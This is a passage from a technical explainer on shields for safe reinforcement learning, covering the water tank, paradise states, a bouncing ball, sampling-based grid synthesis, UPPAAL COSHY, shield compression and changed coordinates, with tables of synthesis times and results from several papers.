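The environment player must not be able to win by doing things that the real tank can't do, such as making 50 litres vanish in a second. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore count any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent. Let $Q$ be the states of the safety automaton and $F$ those other than its error state, and let $Q_M$ and $F_M$ be the same sets for the abstraction. The agent has to keep the game in

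$$(F \times Q_M) \;\cup\; (Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)).$$

The first part contains the pairs in which the agent has broken no rule. The second contains the pairs in which the tank has departed from the model, whether or not the agent has also broken a rule. The game never leaves the second part, so a single paradise state can represent all of it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, under this definition, the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that the safety automaton can enter its error state only if the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. Both results follow from the soundness argument in the previous section.

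Once the tank behaves in a way the model doesn't allow, the shield no longer protects it. Suppose someone opens a second tap and the level falls from 50 litres to 47 in one second. The drop is harmless, but the abstraction has no transition for it, so the game moves to the paradise state. Every action from there counts as winning, so a shield built exactly to the definition would allow every action for the rest of the run, including opening the valve at 98 litres. An engineer could avoid this by raising an alarm and restarting the shield from the measured level, but this would not restore the guarantee, because the second tap might still be open.

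Some errors never lead to the paradise state. If the level sensor reads 5 litres too low, every reading is consistent with the model. The shield allows the valve to open at a reading of 93 litres, when the tank holds 98, and the tank can overflow two seconds later.

Paradise states also make the order of moves important. The tank's automata pair each valve setting with the level that results from it, so the agent must choose the setting before the environment chooses the level. In the paper's general definition, the environment moves first. If that order were used with these automata, the agent could watch the level fall and then choose "open". The model rules out this combination, so the agent would win by contradicting the model, and both limits would disappear.

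### Why the shield can't allow more

As stated in the first section, every action that the shield removes would risk a violation in some environment that fits the model. The proof constructs such an environment from the abstraction by spreading probability evenly over the possible outcomes, so that every transition has a positive probability. Any finite sequence of events that the abstraction permits can then happen. The environment player can force a violation after any action that the shield removes. Because the rule is a safety specification, that violation takes finitely many steps, so it has a positive probability whatever the agent does next.

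Suppose the tank's open valve is equally likely to leave the level in the same litre, raise it by one litre or raise it by two. The agent opens the valve when the level is between 93 and 94 litres. The level passes 99 if it rises by two litres three times in a row, which has probability $1/27$, or about 4%. The agent cannot prevent this, because closing the valve early would break the other rule.

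The argument requires a safety specification and an abstraction without dead ends, which are states from which every continuation leads to the abstraction's error state. If there were dead ends, the game might let the environment threaten the agent with a sequence of events that no real run could complete. The researchers assume the designer has removed these states.

Better knowledge of the tank helps only if the abstraction can represent it. Suppose an engineer learns that the inflow never exceeds 1.5 litres a second. The true limit for opening is then $99 - 3 \times 1.5 = 94.5$ litres. But the abstraction with one-litre cells stays the same, because a rise of 1.5 litres can still raise the level by two cells. The shield would still block at 93. To benefit, the engineer would have to switch to half-litre cells and solve a game of 1,202 states.

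### What the learner has to observe

The convergence result from the first section treats the environment and the shield as a single MDP, whose states pair a state of the environment with a state of the shield, so the agent has to observe the state of the shield. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres, the valve is open, and the agent chooses "close". If the valve has been open for three seconds, the shield allows the choice. If it has been open for only one second, the shield keeps the valve open. An agent that observes only the level and the position of the valve can't tell these situations apart, so "close" has different consequences in what looks like the same state. Giving the agent the state of the shield as an extra input solves the problem but gives it more states to learn about.

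The agent doesn't need this input if the rule concerns only the current state, as in "the level stays between 1 and 99 litres", and the last observation determines the state of the abstraction. The tank meets only the second condition, because the level can be read directly but the rule about wear depends on the past.

When the agent submits a ranking of actions and none of them is safe, the shield picks a replacement. The proof also requires the shield to draw this replacement from a probability distribution that may depend on the current state and the ranking but doesn't change over time. The proof wouldn't cover a shield that gradually shifted toward the replacements with the best rewards. The tank meets this requirement automatically because it has only two valve settings, so there is never more than one possible replacement.

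The theorem guarantees only the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less reward than the best safe policy if the abstraction is coarse. It also doesn't add a convergence guarantee to algorithms that lack one, such as the deep Q-networks in two of the paper's experiments.

### Six models and the time to solve them

Alshiekh and colleagues published the work as a preprint in 2017 and at the AAAI conference in 2018. The two versions share most of their experiments, but the submarine game Seaquest appears only in the preprint and a Pac-Man maze only in the conference version. All the shields ran on a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory. The times in the table are for computing the shield. Where the versions differ, the table follows the preprint.

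| Environment | What the model had to cover | Safety rule | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of 9 × 9 cells | walls, bombs and the robot's moves | don't hit a wall, and don't stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s |
| Grid of 15 × 9 cells | walls and a second robot circling the centre | don't hit a wall or the other robot | 0.6 s |
| Car driving around a block | which sides of the car are within 60 pixels of a wall | don't hit a wall | 2 s |
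| Seaquest | depth, oxygen and number of divers on board | surface before the oxygen runs out, and don't surface without divers while there is plenty left | not given |
| Water tank | level and recent valve settings | as above | under 1 s |
| Pac-Man maze of 18 × 5 cells | the maze and a moving ghost | don't touch the ghost | under 7 s |

Solving the game was evidently not a problem. The paper doesn't report how long its authors took to write the models, which takes more time than solving the game when people do it by hand.

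The models are small because enforcing the rules takes little information. The car moves 3 pixels per step and can turn by at most 7.5 degrees. If it heads straight for a wall and turns as sharply as it can, it is parallel to the wall after 12 steps and only about 23 pixels closer. A warning at 60 pixels leaves plenty of room, so the shield doesn't need the car's exact position. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the simulation, while the shielded one learned faster and never crashed.

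In Seaquest, the agent steers a submarine, picks up divers and fights other vessels. It receives only images of the screen. The shield takes the depth, the oxygen and the number of divers from the game simulator's internal state, so it doesn't have to extract them from pixels. The shielded agent broke neither rule, but it scored no better than the unshielded one.

The shield's effect on learning also varied in the other experiments. In the tank, agents with and without a shield both found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones found it much sooner. In the larger grid, the only agent that found the best path ranked three actions at a time and wasn't punished when the shield corrected it. Shielded agents that proposed a single action or were punished settled on a longer path. So a sound model isn't enough to speed up learning, which also depends on how the shield and the learning algorithm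 exchange information.

### Is the modelling effort well spent?

Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach. They argue that it is unavoidable because, if the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment, information about which actions are safe in each state has to come from somewhere. They conclude that where learning has to be safe, the effort of building an abstraction is "well-spent", because it makes learning safe and often faster.

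Their experiments support this only for models that are correct. The researchers generated the tank's MDP themselves for an example they had already modelled, and they describe their models of the grid worlds as precise. They ran no experiment in which the environment departs from its abstraction. The absence of violations therefore confirms that the construction works as proved, but we learn little from it about how often a handwritten model of a real tank would be right.

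Two of the same researchers, Bloem and Könighofer, are more cautious in the 2025 review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It concedes that a shield is correct only if its model is, and that no shield can guarantee that a vision system has classified an object correctly. The first open problem it lists is how to obtain a reliable model of the world.

A shield can fail when its model is wrong, as happened in an experiment with the game Seaquest. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) built a shield on the assumption that the submarine uses one unit of oxygen per step under water. This was true during training, and the shielded agent met its safety requirement in every episode. They then changed the game so that oxygen drained twice as fast once it fell to a certain threshold, and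 the same shield's success rate dropped from 1.00 to 0.00. A shield built from the correct oxygen model kept its success rate at 1.00, so that one wrong assumption caused the failure.

They propose a shield that checks its assumptions at run time. When the environment violates one, a program weakens the assumption to fit what has happened, relaxes the agent's requirements if they have become impossible to satisfy, and solves the game again. In Seaquest, this shield also achieved a success rate of 1.00. It dropped only the requirement to reach some of the divers, and still required the submarine never to run out of oxygen.

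However, the repair can't begin until the environment has violated an assumption. The submarine still had oxygen left when the faster drain began, so there was time to react. With the water tank at 93 litres and the valve just opened, the first sign of a stronger inflow might come too late, because the agent has already committed to keeping the valve open for three seconds. Repair can also weaken the safety rule. In another experiment, the controller of a mine pump has to pump when the water is high and stop when there is methane. The original model assumes that high water and methane never coincide. When they did, the program dropped the requirement to pump when methane was present, and the reported success rate of 1.00 refers to this weaker rule.

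The same experiments include two learning algorithms that try to satisfy safety constraints without a shield. In Seaquest, both kept the submarine supplied with oxygen even after the change, but they played very cautiously and earned a reward of about 20, compared with 59 for the self-repairing shield and 76 for the shield with the correct model. In the mine, they followed the rules during training but almost always failed after the change. So a model can be worth the effort of building for performance as well as safety, but in these experiments that depended on having the right model or repairing the wrong one in time.

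Pranger and Könighofer (2026) report in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that shielding has seen limited use in reinforcement learning research. They attribute this mainly to a lack of convenient software, but also to the modelling, which can take substantial effort and requires a specialized language that many practitioners don't know. Their software writes the models automatically for a family of grid worlds, where the definition of the environment already contains every rule. For any other environment, the user has to write the model by hand, along with a function that translates each observation into a state of that model.

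## A bouncing ball with a grid built from simulations

The water tank's transitions could be calculated by hand from four flow limits. This is not feasible when a system obeys differential equations and its grid has millions of cells. In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues use a program to find the transitions by simulating the system from several points in every cell. Someone still has to write the simulator, but Brorholt and colleagues consider this realistic because engineers can typically derive a model from first principles and express what they don't know as probabilities.

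Their running example is a ball that loses speed each time it bounces. Every 0.1 seconds a player decides whether to hit it from above, and the ball must never come to rest.

### How the ball moves and when it is lost

The state of the ball is its height $p$ in metres and its velocity $v$ in metres per second, with upward velocities positive. The ball starts at rest, 7 to 10 metres up, and falls under gravity. Each time it hits the ground, it bounces back up with a random 85% to 97% of its speed.

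A hit has an effect only if the ball is at least 4 metres up, and the effect depends on how the ball is moving:

- If the ball is rising at speed $v$, the hit sends it down at between $0.9v + 4$ and $v + 4$ m/s.
- If it is falling at less than 4 m/s, the hit speeds it up to 4 m/s.
- If it is already falling faster than that, the hit does nothing.

The ball counts as dead when it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less. The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each hit, so the aim is to hit the ball as rarely as is safe.

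Once the ball's bounces no longer reach 4 metres, no hit can save it. A ball that peaks just below 4 metres lands at almost 9 m/s. Even if it lost the full 15% of its speed at every bounce, it would bounce more than a dozen times over more than nine seconds before it counted as dead. The player makes over 90 decisions in that time, none of which can change the outcome. A one-step check would detect no problem until the very end.

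Brorholt and colleagues also trained an agent without a shield, with a penalty of 1,000 for a dead ball. It hit the ball about 48 times in two minutes on average, but its strategy was still not safe.

### Cells, and the trouble with exact transitions

The grid divides both axes into intervals of length $\gamma$, called the granularity. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every state lies in exactly one cell. At $\gamma = 0.02$, a cell covers 2 cm of height and 0.02 m/s of velocity, and the grid has 900,000 cells. At $\gamma = 0.01$, it has 3.6 million.

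The soundness proof given earlier covers this grid, provided that the game includes every real transition. So for each action and each pair of cells, the program has to know whether some state in $C$ can reach some state in $C'$ within 0.1 seconds. In free flight, a ball at $(p,v)$ is after $t$ seconds at

$$F((p,v),t) = \left(p + vt - \tfrac{9.81}{2}t^2,\; v - 9.81t\right).$$

If the player doesn't hit, there are two ways to get from $C$ to $C'$. The ball may fly there directly, which means that $F((p,v),0.1) \in C'$ for some $(p,v)$ in $C$. Or it may bounce on the way, in which case there must also be an impact time $t' \le 0.1$, an impact velocity $v'$ and a factor $\beta$ between 0.85 and 0.97 such that

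$$F((p,v),t') = (0,v') \quad\text{and}\quad F((0,-\beta v'),\,0.1-t') \in C'.$$

An algorithm can decide such statements about polynomials, but its running time can be doubly exponential. If the equations of motion contain sines or cosines, the problem becomes undecidable, meaning no algorithm can settle every case.

The method goes back to Brorholt's master's thesis, *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (2022). He first tried to do the calculation exactly, and found a usable formula for free flight but not for the case in which the ball might bounce. The mathematics program Maple produced intermediate results hundreds of lines long and no viable answer. He then turned to simulation, which he calls the "barbaric" method in reference to the computer scientist Oded Maler.

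### Simulating from a few points in each cell

For each cell and action, the program does the following:

1. It places $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of the cell, which makes $n^k$ points if there are $k$ dimensions.
2. It applies the action at each point and simulates the system until the next decision.
3. It adds a transition to every cell in which a simulation ends.

Bounces and hits are partly random, so one simulation per point doesn't cover every outcome. The program can treat the random quantity as an extra dimension and place points along that too. If the designer knows the worst value, the program can use that value alone. For the ball, Brorholt and colleagues assume the greatest possible loss of speed.

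Every transition found this way is real, up to numerical error, but the simulations may miss others. For example, take $\gamma = 0.02$ and the cell with heights from 5.00 to 5.02 and velocities from 0.08 to 0.10. Suppose the player doesn't hit and the program simulates only from the four corners ($n = 2$). These simulations end in four different cells. But a ball that starts at height 5.00 with velocity 0.09 ends at height 4.95995 with velocity −0.891, which is in a fifth cell. A grid of three by three points finds that cell too.

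Only about 1% of the states in the starting cell make the missing transition. The fifth cell also borders cells that the program did find, so it probably has the same verdict as they do, in which case the omission does no harm. Brorholt and colleagues explain in much the same way why sampling works well in practice. Sampling more points makes the set of transitions nearly complete, and a game on coarse cells is often robust to small errors in that set.

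They tested the model's completeness by drawing 100 million random states, picking a random action in each, and checking whether the model contained the resulting transition. With $n = 3$ and a granularity of 1 or finer, it contained more than 99% of them. Adding points raised this share more than shrinking the cells did. However, the test counts all states equally, and a missing transition matters only if it leads to a losing cell.

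Brorholt's thesis compares two finished shields for the ball, one computed with 16 points per cell and the other with 256. They differ in 88 of 520,000 cells, and the one computed with more points is stricter.

### What the grid costs

If the grid has $N$ cells and the agent has $|A|$ actions, the program runs

$$|A| \cdot N \cdot n^k$$

simulations. Since halving the granularity multiplies $N$ by $2^k$, it multiplies the number of simulations by the same factor. For the ball, with two actions and two dimensions, $\gamma = 0.01$ and $n = 4$ require about 115 million simulations.

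Brorholt and colleagues compared sampling against JuliaReach, a program that computes a region certain to contain every state the system can reach. It does this by dividing each 0.1-second period into small time steps. A shield built from such regions is safe by construction. Both methods ran on the same desktop computer. In the last column, "start is losing" means that the environment wins the game from the ball's starting position, so there is no usable shield.

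| Method | Granularity | Setting | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 2 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 4 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.02 | n = 16 | 11 min 3 s | no unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 2 | 16 min 49 s | no unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 4 | 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| Sampling | 0.01 | n = 16 | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run found |
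| JuliaReach | 0.01 | step 0.002 s | 24 h 30 min | start is losing |
| JuliaReach | 0.01 | step 0.001 s | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

With 3.6 million cells, sampling at $n = 4$ was about 130 times as fast as the JuliaReach run that succeeded. The sampling times fit a constant of roughly 16 minutes plus an amount proportional to the number of points. Going from $n = 2$ to $n = 4$ added only about two minutes, so there is little reason to use fewer points at this granularity.

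At $\gamma = 0.02$, JuliaReach couldn't prove that a safe strategy exists, perhaps because the regions it computed were too large. At $\gamma = 0.01$, its shield largely agreed with the one built from simulations but was slightly stricter.

Waiting 41 hours for a proof might be acceptable for a machine that will run for years, but the ball is an easy case. It has only two dimensions, and JuliaReach handles its kind of equations relatively efficiently. Adding a third dimension with 100 intervals would increase the time to almost six months, even if each query took no longer.

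### What the confidence intervals cover

A shield built from sampled transitions has no proof of safety, so Brorholt and colleagues tested theirs. They ran a million episodes in which an agent chose actions at random and the shield corrected it. If no violation occurred, they calculated a 99% confidence interval for the probability that an episode is safe. For the ball, they report an interval from 99.9999% to 100%.

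A million episodes without a violation support a slightly weaker claim. If more than about one episode in 200,000 were unsafe, a million episodes would almost certainly have included a violation. The safety interval is therefore about 99.9995% to 100%, the same one the paper reports for its other systems. The narrower interval it reports for the ball would require several million episodes.

Each episode lasts two minutes, so one failure in 200,000 episodes is about one failure in nine months of continuous play. The test can't rule out a failure rate that low. JuliaReach's shield has no such failure rate if the model is correct.

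The interval also applies only to the agent in the test. The researchers chose a random agent because a trained one may have learned to be safe most of the time, and would then rarely test the shield. But for the ball, a random agent is probably an easy case too. It hits about half the time when the shield leaves it a choice, which keeps the ball high and away from the cells where a missing transition could matter. An agent that has learned to hit less often will spend more time near those cells. Brorholt's thesis includes a harder test, with an agent that never hits unless the shield forces it to. He observed no dead balls with that agent either, though in far fewer runs.

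The episodes came from a model of the ball, so they can't show whether a real ball loses more than 15% of its speed on some patch of ground.

### Why too few points make a game look winnable

Missing transitions can only enlarge the winning region, so a shield built from fewer points tends to look more permissive. In the ball's game at $\gamma = 0.02$ and $n = 2$, the shield allowed an unsafe run for this reason.

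Brorholt and colleagues built shields for three more engineering systems, two of them industrial. In cruise control, a car has to follow another as closely as possible without crashing, while the car in front accelerates and brakes freely. A DC-DC converter raises a voltage from 10 to 15 volts and has to keep the output within half a volt of the target. An oil pump has to keep the volume in a tank between two limits, although consumption varies unpredictably around a known pattern.

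| System | Granularity | Cells | n | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | start is losing |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 2 | 13 min 16 s | no unsafe run found |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 4 | 35 min 55 s | no unsafe run found |
| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | no unsafe run found |
| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | start is losing |
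| DC-DC converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 4 | 3 min 30 s | start is losing |
| DC-DC converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 4 | 18 min 11 s | no unsafe run found |
| DC-DC converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 4 | 1 h 19 min | no unsafe run found |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | start is losing |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 2 | 32 min 15 s | no unsafe run found |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | no unsafe run found |

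The converter at $\gamma = 0.05$ is the odd case. The agent wins the game with two points per dimension but loses with three or four. The extra points can only have added possible environment transitions on this grid, so the win at $n = 2$ depended on missing some of them. Even so, the shield built from the $n = 2$ game had no violations in a million episodes.

On the finer grids, at 0.02 and 0.01, the agent wins with four points per dimension, so apparently the converter can be kept safe and the grid at 0.05 is too coarse to show it. The coarse cells seem to have added runs that the real converter can't produce, and the missing transitions removed some of them, which happened to leave a shield that worked. The ball's shield at $n = 2$ had the same defect and failed. A designer who checked only whether the game is winnable couldn't tell these two shields apart, and the converter's shield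 also passed the statistical test. A better check is to raise $n$ and see whether the start stays winning.

Halving the granularity for cruise control multiplied the number of cells by eight, as expected in three dimensions. The oil pump, which has the most dimensions, took ten times as long with $n = 4$ as with $n = 2$. Simulations take up most of the time there, so extra points are no longer quick to add.

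In earlier work on cruise control, people carefully designed a safety strategy for the car. The sampling method needed only the simulator and a granularity as inputs, and it took half an hour.

### Training with the shield or adding it later

In most cells of the ball's shield, either both actions are allowed or the ball is already lost. In a narrow strip between these regions, the shield allows only a hit. The edge of the strip looks like a staircase, and each step is as long as the distance the ball travels in 0.1 seconds.

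Brorholt and colleagues tested whether it matters when a shield is introduced. They applied the pre-shield from the start of training and the post-shield only after training.

For cruise control, the cost is the distance to the car in front, added up over two minutes. The pre-shielded agent had a cost of 6,912. The post-shielded agent had a cost of 11,371 when the shield picked its replacements at random from the safe actions. The researchers then tried three better ways of choosing the replacement, with 4,000 more training episodes for this choice:

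| Agent | Cost | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Post-shield, random replacement | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Post-shield, fewest interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |
| Post-shield, lowest cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Post-shield, agent's own preference | 11,493 | 14.6 |
| Pre-shield | 6,912 | – |

Even the best of these lowered the cost by only 5%, while the pre-shielded agent's cost was 39% lower. The post-shielded agent had learned its strategy when it could still take actions that the shield forbids, and choosing the corrections more cleverly doesn't fix that strategy.

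Brorholt's thesis shows the mechanism more clearly, with the ball. These are medians for agents with 12,000 training runs, except for the agent that never hits, which needs no training:

| Agent | Hits in 2 minutes | Dead balls per run |
|---|---|---|
| No shield, penalty 10 | 0 | 5.06 |
| No shield, penalty 1,000 | 39.5 | 0.006 |
| Post-shield, penalty 1,000 | 63.7 | 0 |
| Never hits unless the shield forces it | 69.2 | 0 |
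| Pre-shield | 36.9 | 0 |

With a penalty of 10, the agent let the ball die and took the penalty. With a penalty of 1,000, it learned to play well but still occasionally lost a ball. Adding the shield to that agent after training eliminated the deaths but raised the number of hits from about 40 to 64. The shield intervened in only 3.4% of decisions, but it forced 41 hits in a run, about two thirds of the total. It forces a hit only when the ball is about to be lost, which is often a poor moment to hit. An agent that trains with the shield learns to hit earlier, when hits are more effective, and needs the fewest hits of all the agents that keep the ball alive.

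An operator who can retrain the agent should therefore do so with the shield on. A post-shield remains useful for an agent that came from someone else or is too expensive to retrain.

### UPPAAL COSHY and what it automates

In 2023 the researchers still had to program the sampling separately for each system. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into a tool within UPPAAL, a program from Aalborg University for modelling and checking systems that change over time. The user draws the system as an automaton with differential equations and writes a query that states the safety specification and the grid. For the ball, the query specifies 1,300 intervals of velocity between −13 and 13 m/s and 550 intervals of height up to 11 metres. The model also has a second location, called Stop, which the ball enters when it stops bouncing, so there are 1,430,000 cells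 in total.

The tool no longer requires decisions to come at regular intervals. In one variant of the bouncing ball example, the player's turn comes after a random delay of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, and the tool still produces a slightly different shield. But making the method automatic required compromises in three places, and each can affect the guarantee.

The tool can't easily identify which parts of a model are random, so it can't place points along the random quantities or insert their worst values. Instead, it runs the simulator $m$ times from each point. This works for any distribution, including unbounded ones, but it can miss rare outcomes, which the game was meant to weigh the same as common ones. With $n = 3$ and $m = 20$ in two dimensions, each cell and action gets 180 simulations. An outcome with a 1% chance from every point in the cell would be missed in about one cell in six.

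**States outside the grid.** The grid stops at a height of 11 metres, but a ball that the player hits often enough will fly higher. The tool sends every simulation that leaves the grid to one extra cell, which leads only to itself. By default, it reports an error when this happens. The user can also declare the extra cell safe or unsafe, or have the tool decide by sampling states outside the grid. For the ball, the automatic choice is wrong but harmless. The tool samples states such as a ball in the Stop location at a height of 22 metres, finds them unsafe although they can't occur, and produces a shield that forbids hitting a fast ball.

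Declaring the outside of the grid safe makes the shield more permissive. This is reasonable for the ball, which has more than enough energy when it leaves the grid. It is risky in general, because a real system may come back from outside in a losing state, and the game has no transition from the extra cell that represents the outside back into the grid.

**Variables outside the grid.** Every variable in the grid multiplies the number of cells, so the user may leave some out. The tool then gives each omitted variable its initial value in all simulations. For the ball, the user can drop the counter of hits, which affects only the cost, and the timer, which is always zero when the player decides. UPPAAL's documentation page *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* tells users to include all state variables and warns that omitting any may produce an invalid strategy.

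The water tank from the previous section shows how that could happen. Suppose the user left out the variable for how long the valve has held its setting, and its initial value was "three seconds or more". The valve would be free to change in every simulation, so the rule about wear would never prevent a change. The shield would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, and three seconds later the tank could be three litres over capacity.

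### Compressing the shield

A table with 1,430,000 entries is awkward to store on a small embedded device. But most neighbouring cells allow the same actions, so the tool's authors wrote an algorithm, CAAP, that merges them into larger boxes. It starts with a cell and extends it step by step in one dimension or another. An extension is legal if it meets three conditions:

- All cells in the box allow the same actions.
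- The box doesn't overlap a box that is already finished.
- If the box cuts into an old region, what is left of that region is still a single box.

The last condition ensures that the number of boxes never grows. When an extension would violate it, the algorithm tries to expand the box to include the whole region that the extension would have cut. When the box can't be extended further in any dimension, the algorithm starts on the next one.

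A device can't search a list of boxes quickly, so another program arranges them in a decision tree. Each branching point compares one variable with a number, such as whether the velocity is below −4, and each leaf lists the allowed actions. Building the tree cuts some boxes in two again, but this adds little compared with what merging saves. The tree allows exactly the same actions as the table in every state, so compression doesn't affect the shield's safety.

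| System | n | m | Time to build the shield | Cells | Time to compress | Boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 3 | 1 | 218 s | 1,430,000 | 53 s | 2,972 |
| DC-DC converter | 3 | 20 | 1,430 s | 136,800 | 21 s | 571 |
| Random walk | 4 | 20 | 82 s | 40,000 | 1.5 s | 60 |
| Water tank | 3 | 1 | 0.1 s | 168 | 0.1 s | 24 |

In the random walk, a player has to cover a distance before time runs out and chooses between fast steps with a high penalty and slow steps with a low one. The water tank is a simplified version of the one in the previous section, with a pump that the player switches on and off. The ball's figures make the algorithm look slightly better than it is, because half of the ball's cells belong to the Stop location and are all unsafe. Even without those, there are about 240 cells for each box.

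The algorithm is greedy and doesn't always find the smallest set of boxes. Running it again on its own output can reduce the number of boxes further, though most of the reduction comes from the first run.

An agent trained under the compressed shield kept the ball bouncing with about 35 hits in two minutes. Brorholt and colleagues found no violations in 10,000 runs, so the chance of a violation in a run is below about one in 1,900, at 99% confidence. A million runs without a violation would make this bound about a hundred times tighter.

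Compression saves memory on the device but not during synthesis, because the tool has to solve the game on the full grid before it can merge any cells. A coarser grid for the ball produces a stricter shield, or one that allows no action. Brorholt and colleagues describe this as a common problem with rectangular grids. They use far fewer cells for the ball by measuring its energy instead of its height.

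## An oscillator and a ball in better coordinates

A coarse rectangular grid works badly when a system moves at an angle to the grid's axes, because each time the system cuts across a cell, the environment in the game can shift it a little closer to danger. Brorholt and colleagues (2024) keep the rectangular grid but change the quantities on its axes.

### Sixteen cells, all unsafe

The smallest example is an oscillator, the circling point mentioned earlier, which moves clockwise around a disc-shaped obstacle at the origin. The agent's only action does nothing, so there is no strategy to find. The point's distance from the origin never changes, so if it starts outside the obstacle, it is safe forever.

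The grid covers the square from −2 to 2 in both directions with 16 cells of side 1. A step lasts 1.2 seconds and turns the point by 1.2 radians, or about 69 degrees:

$$(x,y) \mapsto (0.36x + 0.93y,\; -0.93x + 0.36y).$$

The four cells that meet at the origin all contain part of the obstacle, however small it is, so they are unsafe from the start. The point $(1,0)$ lies in the cell with $x$ from 1 to 2 and $y$ from 0 to 1. One step takes it to $(0.36, -0.93)$, which is still at distance 1 from the origin but lies in one of the four central cells. Since there is no other action to choose, this one outcome makes the whole starting cell unsafe.

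The same thing happens in the other seven cells that share a side with a central cell, so the first round adds eight cells. The second round adds the four corners. For example, $(1,1)$ moves to $(1.29, -0.57)$, which is in a cell that the first round added. After two rounds, no winning cells are left.

Brorholt and colleagues note that a finer grid could still work for this example. But it would take many more cells to establish something obvious from the shape of the motion.

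### The same game in polar coordinates

Suppose the grid's coordinates are the point's angle $\theta$ and its distance $r$ from the origin. A step now reduces $\theta$ by 1.2 and leaves $r$ unchanged. Each cell covers a range of angles and a range of distances, and can lead only to cells with the same range of distances. The obstacle covers the smallest distances at every angle. No cell outside the obstacle leads into it, so the first marking of unsafe cells is already the solution.

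The simulator still works in $x$ and $y$, so the program finds the successors of a cell in three steps:

1. It maps the cell back to the original coordinates.
2. It simulates one step from there.
3. It maps the results forward to the new coordinates and records the cells they fall in.

Let $f$ be the map to the new coordinates, and let $f^{-1}(t)$ be the set of original states that $f$ sends to $t$. If $\delta(s,a)$ is the set of states that can follow $s$ under action $a$, the successors in the new coordinates are

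$$\delta_{\text{new}}(t,a) = f\big(\delta(f^{-1}(t),a)\big).$$

At run time, the shield applies $f$ to the current state and looks up the cell. The agent can keep learning in the original coordinates.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed this way is also safe in the original coordinates, because the earlier soundness proof works for blocks of any shape. A rectangle of angles and distances is a piece of a ring in the $(x,y)$ plane, so the new grid is another way of dividing the same states into blocks. As on the old grid, step 2 can miss transitions if it simulates only a few points per cell.

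### The ball's energy

For the bouncing ball, the useful quantity is mechanical energy. Per kilogram, a ball at height $p$ with velocity $v$ has energy

$$E = 9.81p + \tfrac{1}{2}v^2.$$

The ball's energy stays constant while it is in the air. A bounce lowers it, and a hit that has any effect raises it. The ball is lost once its energy falls below $9.81 \times 4 = 39.24$, the energy needed to reach 4 metres.

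On the ordinary grid of height and velocity, the game lets the ball lose energy in mid-air. At 10 m/s, even a cell of 2 cm by 0.02 m/s contains states whose energies differ by about 0.4. The environment can have the ball enter the cell at the high-energy end and leave from the low-energy end, and it gets a similar opportunity ten times a second. With energy as an axis, the ball can't lose energy this way between bounces, so the cells can be much larger.

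Brorholt and colleagues keep velocity as the second axis because the shield must also check whether the ball is high enough to hit, which cannot be determined from energy alone. Height follows from energy and velocity as $p = (E - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2)/9.81$, so the map is invertible.

If we keep height instead of velocity, every cell ends up unsafe, because energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling. A hit can help a rising ball but not a fast-falling one, and the shield would have to allow the same actions for both. In general, if $f$ maps several states to the same point, the program has to simulate from all of them, and the shield may allow only actions that are safe for all of them.

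Such a map also makes it harder to mark the cells correctly as safe or unsafe at the start. The paper's formula accepts a cell if each of its points is the image of some safe state. But if $f$ also sends an unsafe state to one of those points, the cell must be marked unsafe, or the guarantee fails. The paper's three case studies avoid this problem because their maps are invertible.

In the 2025 paper on UPPAAL COSHY, Brorholt and colleagues repeat the experiment with their automatic tool. The user adds an energy variable to the model and two functions that convert between the coordinates. The model calls one function just after the player's choice and the other just before the next choice. The grid has 25 intervals of energy from 0 to 100 and 26 intervals of velocity for each of the ball's two locations, which makes 1,300 cells. The tool took 5 seconds to compute the shield, and compression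 reduced it to 79 boxes. On the ordinary grid, the tool took 218 seconds and ended up with 2,972 boxes.

### Three case studies and where their maps came from

The 2024 paper compares old and new coordinates for three systems. The last column gives the size of the decision tree that stores the finished shield.

| System | New coordinates | Cells | Time | Tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | angle and distance from the centre | 176,400 → 27,300 | 2 min 41 s → 10 s | 4,913 → 544 |
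| Bouncing ball | energy and velocity | 520,000 → 650 | 19 min → 1.3 s | 940 → 49 |
| Cart and pole | pole's angle and a corrected angular velocity | 900 → 400 | 512 ms → 244 ms | 99 → 32 |

The 19-minute figure is probably for a larger grid, since the method took only about two minutes for 900,000 cells in the 2023 paper. The speed-up for the ball is therefore likely to be closer to 100-fold than to the 1,000-fold the 2024 paper claims. In the 2025 test it was about 44-fold. The researchers also chose the grid sizes by eye so that the old and new shields would look alike when plotted. Neither shield is strictly more permissive than the other.

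The satellite is the oscillator with two extra actions, which move it inward or outward by 1% per step. It has to avoid several obstacles and stay within a distance of 2 from the centre while collecting as many targets as it can. On the old grid, the shield blocks a wide area around the central obstacle, even though a satellite there could safely keep circling. In polar coordinates, the blocked area fits the obstacle tightly. The saving is smaller than for the ball because the other obstacles still need fairly small cells.

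Both of these maps required expert knowledge. Somebody had to know that circular motion preserves distance and free flight preserves energy.
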